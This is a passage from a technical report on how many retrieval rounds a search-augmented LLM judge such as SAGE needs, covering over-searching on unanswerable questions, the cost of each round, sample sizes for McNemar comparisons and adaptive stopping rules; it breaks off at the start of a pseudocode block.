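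The agent had complete evidence for 76 fewer claims than single pass and gave 34 fewer right verdicts on claims that were supported or refuted. It made up for most of those lost verdicts by abstaining correctly more often. Missing passages may have caused both effects, because a judge with incomplete evidence has less reason to reach a verdict, whether or not it should. But the agent differed from single pass in other ways, and it never found some of the missing evidence.

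A new passage might also affect the verdict by changing the order of the others. In the small AVeriTeC collections, two versions of the search gave the judge the same passages for 99 of 100 claims but in a different order for 31. The judge got 65 verdicts right with the first version and 61 with the second. Switching from the first to the second corrected one verdict and made five right ones wrong. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 22% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that order matters.

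Displacement can't explain SAGE's fall at four rounds, because SAGE's packet keeps every summary.

### When there is no right answer to find

Searching can also make a model answer a question it should have declined. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested this with 1,188 questions, half of which had no proper answer. Some asked about the unknown, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Others assumed something false, such as how many eggs tigers lay, or left out necessary context, such as what the capital of Georgia is, without specifying the country or the US state. The right response was to abstain or ask for clarification. The researchers matched these questions with answerable ones of similar length and subject.

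Nine models answered all the questions without search and then with up to ten searches each. Search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered the share of correct abstentions on the unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. (The individual models' results imply a slightly smaller fall, of about 6 points.) Xie, Gopinath and colleagues report these changes in relative terms, as a gain of 24.0% and a loss of 12.8%. In percentage points, they are 13.3 and 7.0.

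One small model, Hermes3-3B, accounts for much of the loss. Its abstention rate fell from 60.8% to 27.5%, while the other eight models lost about 2.5 points on average. Leaving it out also changes which questions seem to cause the problem:

| Correct abstentions, without → with search | All nine models | Without Hermes3-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | 65.0% → 60.4% | 63.1% → 63.5% |
| False premise | 69.6% → 60.7% | 67.8% → 64.1% |
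| Missing context | 27.7% → 22.0% | 27.1% → 23.2% |

For the other eight models, search did not lower scores on questions about the unknown, but it lowered them by about 4 points on the other two kinds. GPT-4o-mini marked the responses and agreed with human markers only 84% of the time, so marking errors may explain part of this small drop.

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues raised the maximum number of searches for o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, from 0 to 19. Accuracy on answerable questions jumped with the first search, peaked at around seven and then levelled off. As the limit rose, the model correctly declined to answer unanswerable questions less often. A larger search budget can therefore keep making performance on unanswerable questions worse after it has stopped improving accuracy on the others.

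One reason may be that people rarely write pages to explain that a question has no answer. For the unanswerable questions, only 13% to 22% of the retrieved documents suggested that there was no answer. When all the relevant documents seemed to support some answer, the six models in this part of the study correctly abstained only 16% to 20% of the time, compared with 89% to 99% when all the relevant documents suggested that there was no answer.

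These groups contained different questions, so part of the gap may exist because some questions are easier to recognise as unanswerable. For each question, the researchers also added ten artificial documents that pointed out the problem. This raised correct abstentions by only 3.6 points, perhaps because the search often did not return them.

A judge that searches the open web may be more prone to this effect than one that searches a reference work. The same six models abstained correctly 50.2% of the time with an up-to-date copy of Wikipedia and 46.5% of the time with web search, although they were slightly more accurate on the answerable questions with web search.

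The study tested models that answer questions, but Pavlíček and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a judge, which abstained much less often on claims without evidence when it could search all of Wikipedia. SAGE's judge has no verdict of "not enough information", so it should normally reject a definite answer to a question with a false premise if it finds no support for the answer. If another search finds a page that seems to support the answer, the judge may accept it instead, changing a right verdict of False to a wrong verdict of True.

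Clearer instructions increased correct abstentions by more than search had reduced them. When Xie, Gopinath and colleagues told the six models that they could decline to answer, correct abstentions rose from 50.2% to 60.2%, while accuracy on answerable questions fell from 71.4% to 69.9%. Adding examples of good abstentions raised correct abstentions to 63.4% and lowered accuracy to 69.6%.

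## Do harder questions and stronger models justify more rounds?

Badshah and colleagues tested the number of rounds on short factual questions with a small model from 2024, so three rounds might be too few for a harder question or a stronger judge. Studies of models that answer questions partly support this idea. Stronger models often keep improving after three searches, and agents trained for long searches can improve over dozens. There is much less evidence about judges, and some of it suggests the opposite.

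### Questions that take several steps

To answer the question "Which river flows through the city where the author of the novel behind *Blade Runner* was born?" a system has to find out that the author is Philip K. Dick, then that Dick was born in Chicago, and then that the Chicago River flows through the city. Researchers call this a multi-hop question, and each step is a hop. A system that doesn't already know the author can't write the second query until it has read the results of the first, so it needs three rounds even if every search succeeds, and a fourth if one fails.

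Some questions need several facts but only one round of searching. To find out which of two tennis players was born first, a system can look up both birth dates at once, with two queries in the same round. HotpotQA contains questions like this as well as ones that need more than one round, which may be one reason SAGE's later rounds helped so little there.

In one of SAGE's errors, the search seems to have stopped partway along the chain. The question was which tournament had been won several times by a Hong Kong actor, identified only as Michelle Yeoh's co-star in the film *Wing Chun*. SAGE identified the actor as Donnie Yen but found nothing about his tournament wins, so it rejected an answer that the human annotators had accepted. Another query about Yen's competition record might have corrected the verdict.

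### One, two, three or unlimited searches

McCleary and Ghawaly (2026), in *Quantifying the Accuracy and Cost Impact of Design Decisions*, measured how much each extra search helps. They had six models answer questions from three datasets, each with a fixed collection of documents. TriviaQA questions mostly require a single fact, while HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA questions require several. 2WikiMultihopQA is the hardest of the three.

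The models were allowed zero, one, two or three searches, each returning five passages. They could see how many searches they had left and could stop early, but once they reached the limit, the program removed the search tool and they had to answer. Each dataset supplied between 467 and 537 questions, and GPT-4o-mini marked the answers against stored correct ones. McCleary and Ghawaly checked 600 of its marks by hand and found 595 correct.

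The table gives accuracy in per cent with one search, two, three and no limit.

| | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 79 → 82 → 83 → 90 | 70 → 86 → 87 → 93 | 26 → 26 → 32 → 37 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 55 → 65 → 71 → 86 | 61 → 72 → 80 → 78 | 14 → 23 → 26 → 36 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 86 → 86 → 84 → 86 | 66 → 74 → 78 → 80 | 31 → 39 → 42 → 54 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 33 → 61 → 70 → 75 | 41 → 66 → 72 → 69 | 7 → 25 → 27 → 31 |
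| Qwen 3 14B | 47 → 50 → 55 → 55 | 48 → 68 → 69 → 64 | 6 → 17 → 19 → 19 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 56 → 62 → 69 → 68 | 50 → 61 → 63 → 65 | 20 → 19 → 25 → 29 |
| Average | 59 → 68 → 72 → 77 | 56 → 71 → 75 → 75 | 17 → 25 → 28 → 34 |

The second search added 8 to 15 points on average, and the third added about 4 on each dataset. McCleary and Ghawaly conclude that accuracy improves reliably up to about three searches and then levels off. That describes HotpotQA well, but on the other two datasets, removing the limit added another 5 or 6 points. These gains don't show how much a fourth search adds, because a model with no limit may have searched many more times.

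McCleary and Ghawaly also write that accuracy rises "monotonically" with more searches for every model and dataset, but their figures contradict this. On HotpotQA, DeepSeek V3, Gemma and Qwen scored 2.5 to 5 points lower with no search limit than with three searches. Each of these drops could be due to chance. The rise for o4-mini was 6 points, or about 29 questions, which is roughly three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

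The stronger models gained more from removing the limit of three. o4-mini, DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4.1-mini gained an average of 6.4 points across the three datasets, while the other three models gained only 0.5. Six models are too few to establish a rule, but the difference is what one would expect if stronger models write better follow-up queries or are less easily distracted.

Planning made a large difference to the weaker models. When Qwen 3 14B had to write a research plan first, with no limit on searches, its accuracy on HotpotQA was 75.33%. That is better than o4-mini's 70.17% with one search, but well below o4-mini's 86.05% with two. Without a plan, Qwen scored 64.45% with no limit and 69.38% with three searches, so unlimited searching alone doesn't explain the gain. McCleary and Ghawaly didn't test planning with a limit of three, so the plan might have helped just as much there.

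Some of the gain from the second and third searches may not come from extra evidence. DeepSeek V3 scored 55% on TriviaQA with one search, but 87% in another test that allowed unlimited searches and only 500 tokens of writing, which probably left room for only a few searches. McCleary and Ghawaly suggest that models with one search and plenty of room to write used up their allowance on long responses, which would have lowered their scores regardless of the evidence they found.

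Better search results also helped. In a separate test on HotpotQA with no search limit, McCleary and Ghawaly replaced keyword search with a system that fetched 100 passages and used a second model to pick the best five. This added 9.3 points on average, though only 1.1 for o4-mini.

### Agents trained for long searches

Some search agents go far beyond three rounds. Researchers usually measure these agents' searches in tool calls, and one call may search the web, open a page or run code. Ten tool calls can therefore amount to far fewer than ten retrieval rounds.

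*MiroThinker* (2025) describes an agent that can make up to 600 tool calls on one task and becomes more accurate as it makes more of them. *DeepDive* (2025) evaluates a 32-billion-parameter agent on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are deliberately hard to find but easy to check. The agent's accuracy rose steadily with the limit on tool calls. On the Chinese version of the test, it needed a limit above 16 calls to beat the roughly 15% that another model, QwQ-32B, scored with no tools.

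Training strongly affects whether longer searches help. *WebSeer* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained three sizes of the same model on examples of long searches in which an agent checks and revises its answers. The table shows accuracy and the average number of tool calls before and after this training.

| | HotpotQA: calls | HotpotQA: accuracy | SimpleQA: calls | SimpleQA: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
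| 3 billion parameters | 4.3 → 12.4 | 45% → 41% | 4.2 → 11.5 | 41% → 49% |
| 7 billion parameters | 3.0 → 9.2 | 52% → 46% | 3.2 → 11.1 | 52% → 50% |
| 14 billion parameters | 3.6 → 13.4 | 63% → 69% | 3.8 → 10.8 | 65% → 76% |

All three models searched much more, but only the largest improved on both datasets. He and colleagues then trained that model further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. It became more accurate while searching less, reaching 71% on HotpotQA with 7.9 calls and 79% on SimpleQA with 8.6. Training can therefore change how many calls work best for a model.

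Long searches also produce more text than a model can use well. To manage this, the system in *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026) shortens recent results and hides older ones. It can also abandon an attempt and start again from the original question, so a bad start doesn't affect the next attempt. SAGE's append-only memory has no equivalent.

The number of calls an agent makes also depends on the question. *Search-RSI* (2026) tested an agent on questions about images and text. The agent made two to four calls on most questions that needed one fact about something in the image, and five to twelve on those that needed a longer chain of facts. It made more calls than an alternative method, static world growth, on the long-chain questions, but about the same number on the single-fact questions.

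Other agents stop benefiting much sooner. In *InfoMosaic-Bench* (2025), GLM-4.5's accuracy levelled off after eight tool calls, and further calls sometimes lowered it. *Evaluating the Search Agent in a Parallel World* (2026) counted the new relevant facts that GPT-5 and two other agents found with each call. The number dropped quickly over the first three calls and then fluctuated.

Even for agents that benefit from a high limit, a long search is often a bad sign. In *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* (2025), an agent succeeded on only 17.5% of the tasks on which it made more than 40 calls, probably because the hardest tasks took longest. *DeepDive* compared several attempts at the same question and found that choosing the answer that took the fewest calls worked better than choosing the most common answer. Differences in difficulty can't explain that result.

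More searching doesn't always require more rounds. *W&D* (2026) reports that an agent limited to one call per round scored 66% on BrowseComp in an average of 45.7 rounds. With three calls per round, it made about 71 calls instead of 46 and scored 68% in 23.8 rounds. It scored highest, 74% in 23.5 rounds, when it made more calls in the early rounds and fewer later.

### Finding an answer and testing one

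These results don't transfer directly to a judge, because a judge already has an answer to test. If the answer given to the *Blade Runner* question is "the Chicago River" and comes with its reasoning, as the answers in SAGE's experiments do, a judge could check the author, the birthplace and the river with three queries in a single round. On BrowseComp, where answers are hard to find but easy to check, a judge could skip most of the search that makes the questions difficult.

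A wrong answer can take more work to check, because a mistake in the reasoning doesn't prove that the final answer is wrong, as the tennis example showed. If the answer is "the Hudson" because its writer thought Dick was born in New York, one search may reveal that mistake, but the judge may still have to follow the chain to the end.

A judge must also be able to conclude that the evidence is insufficient, because it may be testing a claim that no page settles. The search agents were tested mostly on questions that have answers, so an agent that keeps looking has something to find. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues found that o4-mini declined unanswerable questions less often as its search limit rose, which is a reason not to copy the agents' search limits for a judge.

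In *OpenFC*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) compared search agents on fact-checking. They argue that a fact-checker, unlike an agent that answers questions, has to look for evidence on both sides, distinguish conflicting from insufficient evidence, and abstain when neither verdict is justified. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to do this and tested it against three other agents on six datasets. All the agents had the same instructions, the same search tools and a limit of 30 calls.

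| | Tool calls per claim | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 2.3 | 50.6% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch, 30 billion parameters | 8.9 | 52.4% |
| MiroThinker, 30 billion parameters | 17.5 | 60.5% |
| OpenFC after training on examples | 9.9 | 57.7% |
| OpenFC after reinforcement learning | 9.1 | 70.4% |

MiroThinker searched the most and beat the other agents not trained in fact-checking. But OpenFC was about 10 points more accurate with roughly half as many calls. OpenFC's last training stage raised its accuracy by almost 13 points while slightly reducing the number of calls. On one dataset, that stage also cut exact repeats from 8.3% to 0.2% of its queries and page visits, so more of its calls could find something new.

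Part of OpenFC's lead comes from its training on three of the six test datasets, although Wang and colleagues tested it on different claims from the ones they trained it on. It led MiroThinker by 13 points on those three datasets and by 7 on the others, where most of the lead came from a set of health claims. The comparison suggests that training matters more than the number of calls, but it doesn't show how OpenFC would perform with a higher or lower call limit.

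More searching doesn't always help with difficult claims either. In the study by Pavlíček and colleagues, moving to full collections made the evidence much harder to find, but extra searches recovered little of the lost accuracy.

### Weaker judges

Badshah and colleagues also ran SAGE with small open models as judges. Every judge had three rounds, so the results show the effect of the judge's strength but not whether weaker judges need more or fewer rounds. All the judges in the table assess GPT-4o-mini's answers.

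| Judge | AmbigQA: kappa | HotpotQA: kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.91 | 0.70 |

With one plain search, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.65 on AmbigQA and 0.58 on HotpotQA. After three full rounds, the best small judge scored about the same on AmbigQA, but all the small judges were still below GPT-4o-mini on HotpotQA. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.30 on HotpotQA with three rounds, while GPT-4o-mini scored 0.38 with no search. A developer using one of these small judges would probably gain more from a better model than from a fourth round.

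The small models had trouble following the procedure. Badshah and colleagues report that Mistral 7B, another small judge, didn't always use the required reply format and sometimes wrote irrelevant reflections when the search found no support. In SAGE, a poor reflection can spoil the next query as well as the verdict, so more rounds give a weak judge more chances to make mistakes.

A model's general reputation only roughly predicts how well it will judge. Gemini 1.5 Pro, Google's leading model in 2024, was no better at judging GPT-4o-mini's answers than the small GPT-4o-mini itself. It was clearly worse at judging GPT-3.5's answers to AmbigQA, with a kappa of 0.66 against GPT-4o-mini's 0.80.

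### Stronger judges

A stronger judge may gain less from searching if it already judges well without searching. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), from Apple and Cambridge, show how much this depends on the task in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* They gave judges a web-based fact-checking tool and two tools that run code, one of them for mathematics. The judges had to choose the better of two responses, and the system used a tool only if it seemed suited to the task.

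For long factual responses, the researchers inserted errors into one response of each pair. With a simple instruction to pick the better one, GPT-4o chose correctly 63% of the time without tools and 81% with them. With more detailed instructions, which also told it to write its own answer for comparison, it scored 78% without tools and 80% with them. Better instructions alone therefore produced most of the improvement in accuracy that the fact-checking tool did.

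Results on the other tasks varied:

- On difficult programming problems, running the code raised accuracy from 38% to 72% for GPT-4o with the detailed instructions.
- On one set of hard mathematics problems, the same judge did better without tools, but on another it did better with them.
- On simple programming problems, where the best judges were already right more than 97% of the time, tools lowered accuracy by up to 9%.
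- On general tasks that the tools were not designed for, accuracy fell by less than 2%.

Findeis and colleagues also read 30 cases from the general tasks in which the judge with tools was wrong. In 18 of them, it was wrong without tools as well. In nine, the system had chosen the wrong tool, for example by checking facts when the better response was the one that refused an unsafe request. The study didn't vary the number of searches, so it can't show how many rounds a judge needs. But tools consistently raised accuracy on short factual answers, where the judges already did well without them, which suggests that searching can help a judge that is already very accurate. The losses on simple programming problems may have come from faults in running the code.

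The results for a newer model were also mixed. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 with and without its built-in web search. Search raised its average accuracy across the six fact-checking datasets from 56% to 65%, and its accuracy on AVeriTeC rose by 24 points. But its accuracy didn't change on scientific claims, and it fell by 3 points on climate claims and almost 6 on health claims. The gain on AVeriTeC may be inflated because GPT-5.4 could have found published verdicts on some of the claims. The researchers blocked fact-checking websites for the agents that used their shared tools, but not for GPT-5.4's own search.

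No published experiment seems to have tested a wide range of round counts with a current frontier model as the judge. SAGE used GPT-4o-mini, and Sallami and Aïmeur used GPT-4. Usmanova and colleagues used the much newer Claude Opus 4.8, but stopped at two rounds and saw a gain on only one of two datasets.

A stronger judge could need more rounds if it writes better follow-up queries, which would make later rounds more useful, or fewer if it settles the question with the first search. McCleary and Ghawaly saw both patterns in question-answering models. On HotpotQA, o4-mini gained 6 points when it could search more than three times. On TriviaQA, GPT-4.1-mini scored 86% both with one search and with no limit.

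## What does another round cost, and when is it worth it?

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, another round of SAGE costs about a seventh of a cent and takes about eight seconds. That cost rarely matters, although it can with a more expensive judge. The best number of rounds depends mainly on how often a new search finds missing evidence and how often the extra text makes a correct verdict wrong. Both vary from task to task, so a developer has to measure them.

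### The bill for one answer

N rounds of SAGE need 3N + 1 model calls and N searches. Badshah and colleagues calculate that the default three rounds cost about $0.0043 per answer at April 2026 list prices. They also timed the system on 50 AmbigQA answers. Three rounds took 26.3 seconds on average, one plain search took 3.2 seconds, and a judge without search took 1.7 seconds.

The SAGE paper gives no figures for other numbers of rounds, so the other SAGE rows below are estimates. They assume that every model call costs the same (about $0.00013) and takes the same time (about 2.3 seconds).

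| | Model calls | Searches | Cost per answer | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One plain search | 1 | 1 | about $0.0011 | 3 seconds |
| SAGE, one round | 4 | 1 | about $0.0015 | 10 seconds |
| SAGE, two rounds | 7 | 2 | about $0.0029 | 18 seconds |
| SAGE, three rounds | 10 | 3 | $0.0043 | 26 seconds |
| SAGE, four rounds | 13 | 4 | about $0.0057 | 34 seconds |

Searches make up about 70% of the cost of three rounds, so a cheaper model would save little money. Model calls take up 88% of the time, because each call has to wait for the one before it, so a faster search engine would save little time. If the judge's tokens cost 20 times as much, three rounds would cost about $0.029, and searches would account for only a tenth of that.

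The delay matters most when someone is waiting for the verdict. A developer grading a batch can judge many answers at once. With three rounds each, judging 300 answers takes more than two hours one at a time, but about seven minutes with 20 running in parallel.

Later rounds also cost slightly more than earlier ones, because the model rereads the summaries and reflections stored in SAGE's memory. If each of these texts is 100 tokens long, the model reads 1,100 tokens of stored text over three rounds and 7,400 over ten. At GPT-4o-mini's price, reading those 7,400 tokens costs about $0.001, while ten searches cost $0.01. With a judge 20 times as expensive, reading them would cost about $0.022, more than the searches.

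The cost of each wrong verdict removed is a more useful figure than the cost of a round. Going from one round to three on 300 answers adds about $0.83. On AmbigQA, the extra rounds removed about 26 wrong verdicts, at about 3 cents each. On HotpotQA, they removed about nine, at 9 cents each, and that gain could be due to chance.

### What other fact-checkers pay

FIRE, which searches only when the model is unsure, is much cheaper than SAFE, which runs five searches on every claim. Xie and colleagues recorded what each system cost on the same 559 claims:

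| | Model cost | Search cost | Total per claim | Time for all claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE with GPT-4o | $6.34 | $2.93 | 1.7 cents | 4.6 hours |
| FIRE with GPT-4o | $3.35 | $0.60 | 0.7 cents | 1.3 hours |
| SAFE with GPT-4o-mini | $0.43 | $2.93 | 0.6 cents | 4.3 hours |
| FIRE with GPT-4o-mini | $0.14 | $0.20 | 0.06 cents | 1.3 hours |

FIRE cost less than half as much as SAFE with GPT-4o and about a tenth as much with GPT-4o-mini. Xie and colleagues report larger savings, by a factor of 7.6 on model costs and 16.5 on search costs, but those figures are for GPT-4o-mini and are averages that include other systems that cost more than SAFE. Compared with SAFE alone, FIRE with GPT-4o-mini cut model costs by a factor of about 3 and search costs by a factor of about 15.

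FIRE, the cheaper system, was about as accurate as SAFE. With GPT-4o-mini, its macro-F1 was 0.04 lower than SAFE's on one dataset and 0.02 and 0.05 higher on the other two. But GPT-4o-mini already knew many of the facts in these datasets. Judging by the search bill, FIRE ran only about one search for every three claims. It would have to search more on less familiar claims, so it would save less.

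BAFE, which checks Wikipedia first and runs at most one web search per fact, also saved a lot of money and time. Zhao and colleagues report that it cost $0.067 and took about 7 minutes per response, compared with $0.493 and about 29 minutes for SAFE, when both ran their steps one after another. Fewer searches explain only part of the difference, since BAFE also skips SAFE's check of whether each fact is relevant.

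### Cost per correct response

To compare systems that differ in both cost and accuracy, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues propose a measure called Tokens Per Correctness (TPC). It is the total cost of all responses divided by the number of correct ones, so lower is better. For each question, the cost is

cost = g + 0.25x + 500s

where g is the number of tokens the model writes, x is the number it reads and s is the number of searches. A response counts as correct if the model answers an answerable question correctly or declines an unanswerable one.

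The weight of 500 tokens per search seems far too low. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues base it on prices of $5 per thousand searches and $0.60 per million output tokens, but at those prices one search costs as much as about 8,300 tokens. At SAGE's search price, the figure would be about 1,700. Developers who use TPC should calculate this weight from their own prices.

TPC is also an average, so it can hide how many tokens the last few correct responses took. Suppose one search gives 70 correct responses out of 100 and uses 950 tokens per question, while three searches give 80 and use 2,900. TPC rises from about 1,360 to about 3,630. But the ten additional correct responses required 195,000 more tokens, or 19,500 each, which is the figure that matters when deciding whether to search more.

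We can do the same calculation for o4-mini, which Xie, Gopinath and colleagues tested with different search limits. Accuracy here is the average over answerable and unanswerable questions.

| Search limit | Accuracy | TPC | Cost per question, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.4% | 722 | 414 |
| 1 | 59.9% | 3,527 | 2,111 |
| 3 | 60.9% | 4,661 | 2,836 |
| 7 | 60.7% | 6,510 | 3,951 |
| 19 | 60.1% | 9,120 | 5,477 |

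Raising the search limit from zero to one took about 69,000 more tokens for each additional correct response, and raising it from one to three took about 73,000. Above three, token use kept rising but accuracy did not. Going from one to three added only about 12 correct responses across 1,188 questions, which could be chance. The absolute token figures are also uncertain, because the study's main experiment gives a TPC of only about 1,020 for the same model with up to ten searches.

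### A simple model of the best number

A small calculation shows how the benefits and harms of searching combine. Its numbers are invented for illustration and don't come from any study.

Suppose each round has a 60% chance of finding the decisive evidence if earlier rounds have missed it. Finding it raises accuracy by 35 percentage points. Every round after the first also does harm, lowering accuracy by h points. The first round then adds 0.6 × 35 = 21 points. The second helps only in the 40% of cases where the first failed, so it adds 0.4 × 21 = 8.4 points before harm. In general, round n adds

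35 × 0.6 × 0.4ⁿ⁻¹

points before harm, and another round is worth running as long as this is more than h. The table shows the total gain over not searching for two values of h.

| Rounds | Added by this round, before harm | Total gain if h = 2 | Total gain if h = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 27.4 | 29.2 |
| 3 | 3.4 | **28.8** | 32.4 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 28.1 | 33.5 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 26.6 | 33.8 |
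| 6 | 0.2 | 24.9 | **33.9** |
| 7 | 0.1 | 22.9 | 33.7 |

With h = 2, three rounds are best and a fourth lowers accuracy slightly, as in SAGE's chart. With h = 0.2, six rounds are best, although the sixth adds less than 0.02 points, too little for any realistic experiment to detect. Three rounds are best for any h between about 1.3 and 3.4. In a test with 300 answers, an h in that range means a net loss of four to ten right verdicts per round from harm alone. Nobody has measured h for SAGE.

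The model can include the price of each round as a further loss. If a round costs $0.0014 and a right verdict is worth 7 cents to the developer, the round has to raise accuracy by at least 2 points to pay for itself. If a right verdict is worth $1, 0.14 points are enough. The value depends on the use, and Xie, Gopinath and colleagues note that a long search makes more sense for a medical diagnosis than for casual conversation.

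Changing one assumption at a time moves the best number a long way:

| | Best number if h = 2 | Best number if h = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 3 | 6 |
| Evidence is easy to find (90% per round) | 2 | 3 |
| Evidence is hard to find (30% per round) | 5 | 12 |
| Judge is usually right without it (evidence adds 5 points) | 1 | 3 |
| Each round has to earn 2 points to pay for itself | 2 | 3 |

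"Easier" claims can therefore call for fewer rounds for two reasons: the first search usually finds the evidence, or the judge hardly needs it.

The model's gains of 8.4 points from the second search and 3.4 from the third are at least plausible. In McCleary and Ghawaly's experiment, the second search added 8 to 15 points on average and the third about 4. Those are net gains, so they already account for any harm the extra searches did. They may not apply to a judge, because the experiment tested models that answer questions.

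The model's most doubtful assumption is that every round has the same chance of success. In practice, the claims still unsettled after two rounds tend to be the hard ones. Suppose each round has a 90% chance of finding the evidence for half the claims and a 30% chance for the other half. The first round still finds the evidence for 60% of all claims, but the second finds it for 15%, compared with 24% in the original model. The fourth finds it for slightly more than in the original model, because many hard claims are left. With h = 2, the best single budget for this mixture is still three rounds. If the system could tell easy claims from hard ones, giving the easy ones two rounds and the hard ones five would raise average accuracy by another 1.9 points.

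The model also leaves out questions that need several facts, where the first round may not help until the second finds the remaining facts. It treats the harm from each round as constant, although a fourth summary may do more damage than a second. Because its gains shrink smoothly, it can't produce the dip at two rounds that Badshah and colleagues reported.

### Choosing the number on real cases

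A developer can skip the model and measure the net effect of each round directly. This requires a sample of answers like those the judge will evaluate, each labeled by people. The sample should include plenty of wrong answers, to show whether the judge accepts too many of them.

The sample has to be fairly large. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for comparing two systems on the same cases. If d is the share of verdicts that change and g is the net gain, both as fractions, the number of cases needed for an 80% chance of detecting the gain is about

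7.85 × (d − g²) / g²

If an extra round changes 10% of verdicts, you need about 310 answers to detect a net gain of 5 points, about 860 for 3 points, and about 2,000 for 2 points. Kotawala warns that a common shortcut with standard sample-size calculators gives only half the number needed, in one example 515 cases instead of 1,028.

The next step is to test one, two, three and four rounds on the same answers. For SAGE, a single four-round run is enough, because the early rounds don't depend on how many will follow. The developer can save the memory after each round and ask for a verdict from each saved version. This takes 16 model calls and four searches per answer, compared with 34 calls and ten searches for four separate runs. The single run costs about $3 for 500 answers. This shortcut wouldn't work for McCleary and Ghawaly's system, which gives its models a count of the searches they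 have left.

Then the developer counts repairs and damages between each number of rounds and the next. Here is an invented result for 500 answers:

| | Repairs | Damages | Net change | Probability of a split this uneven by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round to two | 45 | 12 | +6.6 points | under 0.1% |
| Two rounds to three | 20 | 8 | +2.4 points | 3.6% |
| Three rounds to four | 9 | 13 | −0.8 points | 52% |

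The last column comes from McNemar's test. In the second row, 28 verdicts changed. If repairs and damages were equally likely, the number of damages would behave like the number of heads in 28 tosses of a fair coin. There are 2²⁸ = 268,435,456 possible sequences of tosses, and 4,791,323 of them have eight heads or fewer. Doubling that share, to include splits at least as uneven in the other direction, gives 2 × 4,791,323 / 268,435,456 = 0.036.

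The usual standard for statistical significance is a p-value below 5%, but making three comparisons increases the chance of at least one false positive. A simple correction divides the threshold by three, lowering it to about 1.7%. The gain from the third round is then no longer significant, because its p-value is 3.6%.

The 95% interval for the third round's gain is 0.3 to 4.5 points. At the central estimate of 2.4 points, each additional right verdict costs about 6 cents. For the fourth round, the interval runs from a loss of 2.6 points to a gain of 1.0, and even at a gain of 1.0, each additional right verdict would cost 14 cents. Three rounds are a sensible provisional choice here if a right verdict is worth more than 6 cents.

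Very small samples can't show whether another round is worth it. If fewer than six verdicts change, McNemar's test can't find a significant difference at the 5% level, even when all the changes go the same way. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026), for example, compared AI models with human listeners at noticing faults in audio clips, using at most eight clips per comparison. Seven of the 48 comparisons first appeared to show a real difference, but only two of those passed the paired test.

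Repeating runs with the same number of rounds shows how much the verdicts vary without an extra round. This check matters because the judge in the study by Pavlíček and colleagues changed some verdicts even on identical requests. If going from three rounds to four changes 22 verdicts, and two runs of three rounds also differ on about 20, the fourth round probably didn't cause most of the changes. Each repeat should redo the searches as well as the verdicts, since search results can change from day to day.

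Averaging over repeats also makes small effects easier to detect. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the noise from a model's varying output from the noise from the choice of questions. On a test with 164 programming problems, the difference between a typical pair of models had to reach 11 points to stand out from chance when the analysis ignored that both models had answered the same questions. Comparing the models question by question lowered this threshold to 8 points, and averaging over repeated runs as well lowered it to between 2 and 4. A judge that gives nearly the same verdicts every time would gain less from averaging. Repeats can't replace a larger sample, because they don't reduce the noise from the choice of questions.

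The last step is to compare the chosen number of rounds with the next lower number on fresh labelled answers. The ordinary 5% standard applies because this is a single comparison. If the third round really adds 2.4 points and changes 5.6% of verdicts, as in the invented result, the formula gives a sample size of about 750 new answers. Labelling more is safer because the first sample probably overstates the gain somewhat. If the gain disappears on the new answers, two rounds are the better default.

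## Can the evaluator decide for itself when to stop?

Adaptive stopping would let the evaluator stop early on easy answers and keep searching on hard ones. For a cheap judge, the saving is small. If SAGE ran one round on half of its answers and three on the rest, the average cost would fall from $0.0043 to about $0.0029 per answer, and the average time from 26 seconds to 18. If stopping early also made one more verdict in 100 wrong, the saving would be worthwhile only where a correct verdict is worth less than 14 cents.

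A stopping rule therefore has to be accurate to be useful. The published rules save searches, usually with little loss of accuracy, but they often stop at the wrong time. None of the tests below shows a rule giving clearly more accurate verdicts than a well-chosen fixed number of searches.

### What the evaluator can go by

An evaluator can't see whether it has already found the decisive evidence, so it has to rely on indirect signals. Each can fail in both directions:

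| Signal | Stops too early when | Searches too long when |
|---|---|---|
| The judge is confident in its verdict | Its confidence comes from outdated knowledge or partial evidence | No page can settle the claim, so it never becomes confident |
| The evidence looks sufficient | It mistakes related text for proof | It wants an explicit statement of something the evidence already implies |
| New results add nothing new | Every query repeats the same mistake | Each page adds new but irrelevant details |

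Repeated results are especially hard to interpret. In *Test-Time Strategies for More Efficient and Accurate Agentic RAG*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied Search-R1, a question-answering agent trained with reinforcement learning to search, which often retrieved documents it had already read. When the researchers replaced the repeats with new documents, the average number of searches per question rose slightly, from 2.39 to 2.50. When a second model kept a running list of useful facts from earlier documents, the average fell to 2.14 and accuracy rose from 46.4% to 49.0%. The agent seems to have repeated itself partly because it lost track of what it had read. Stopping at the first repeat would have saved a search but left useful facts from the earlier documents unused.

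### FIRE's rule: answer if confident

In FIRE, a single instruction asks the model for either a verdict or a query, depending on its confidence:

```
evidence = empty
for i = 1 to N:
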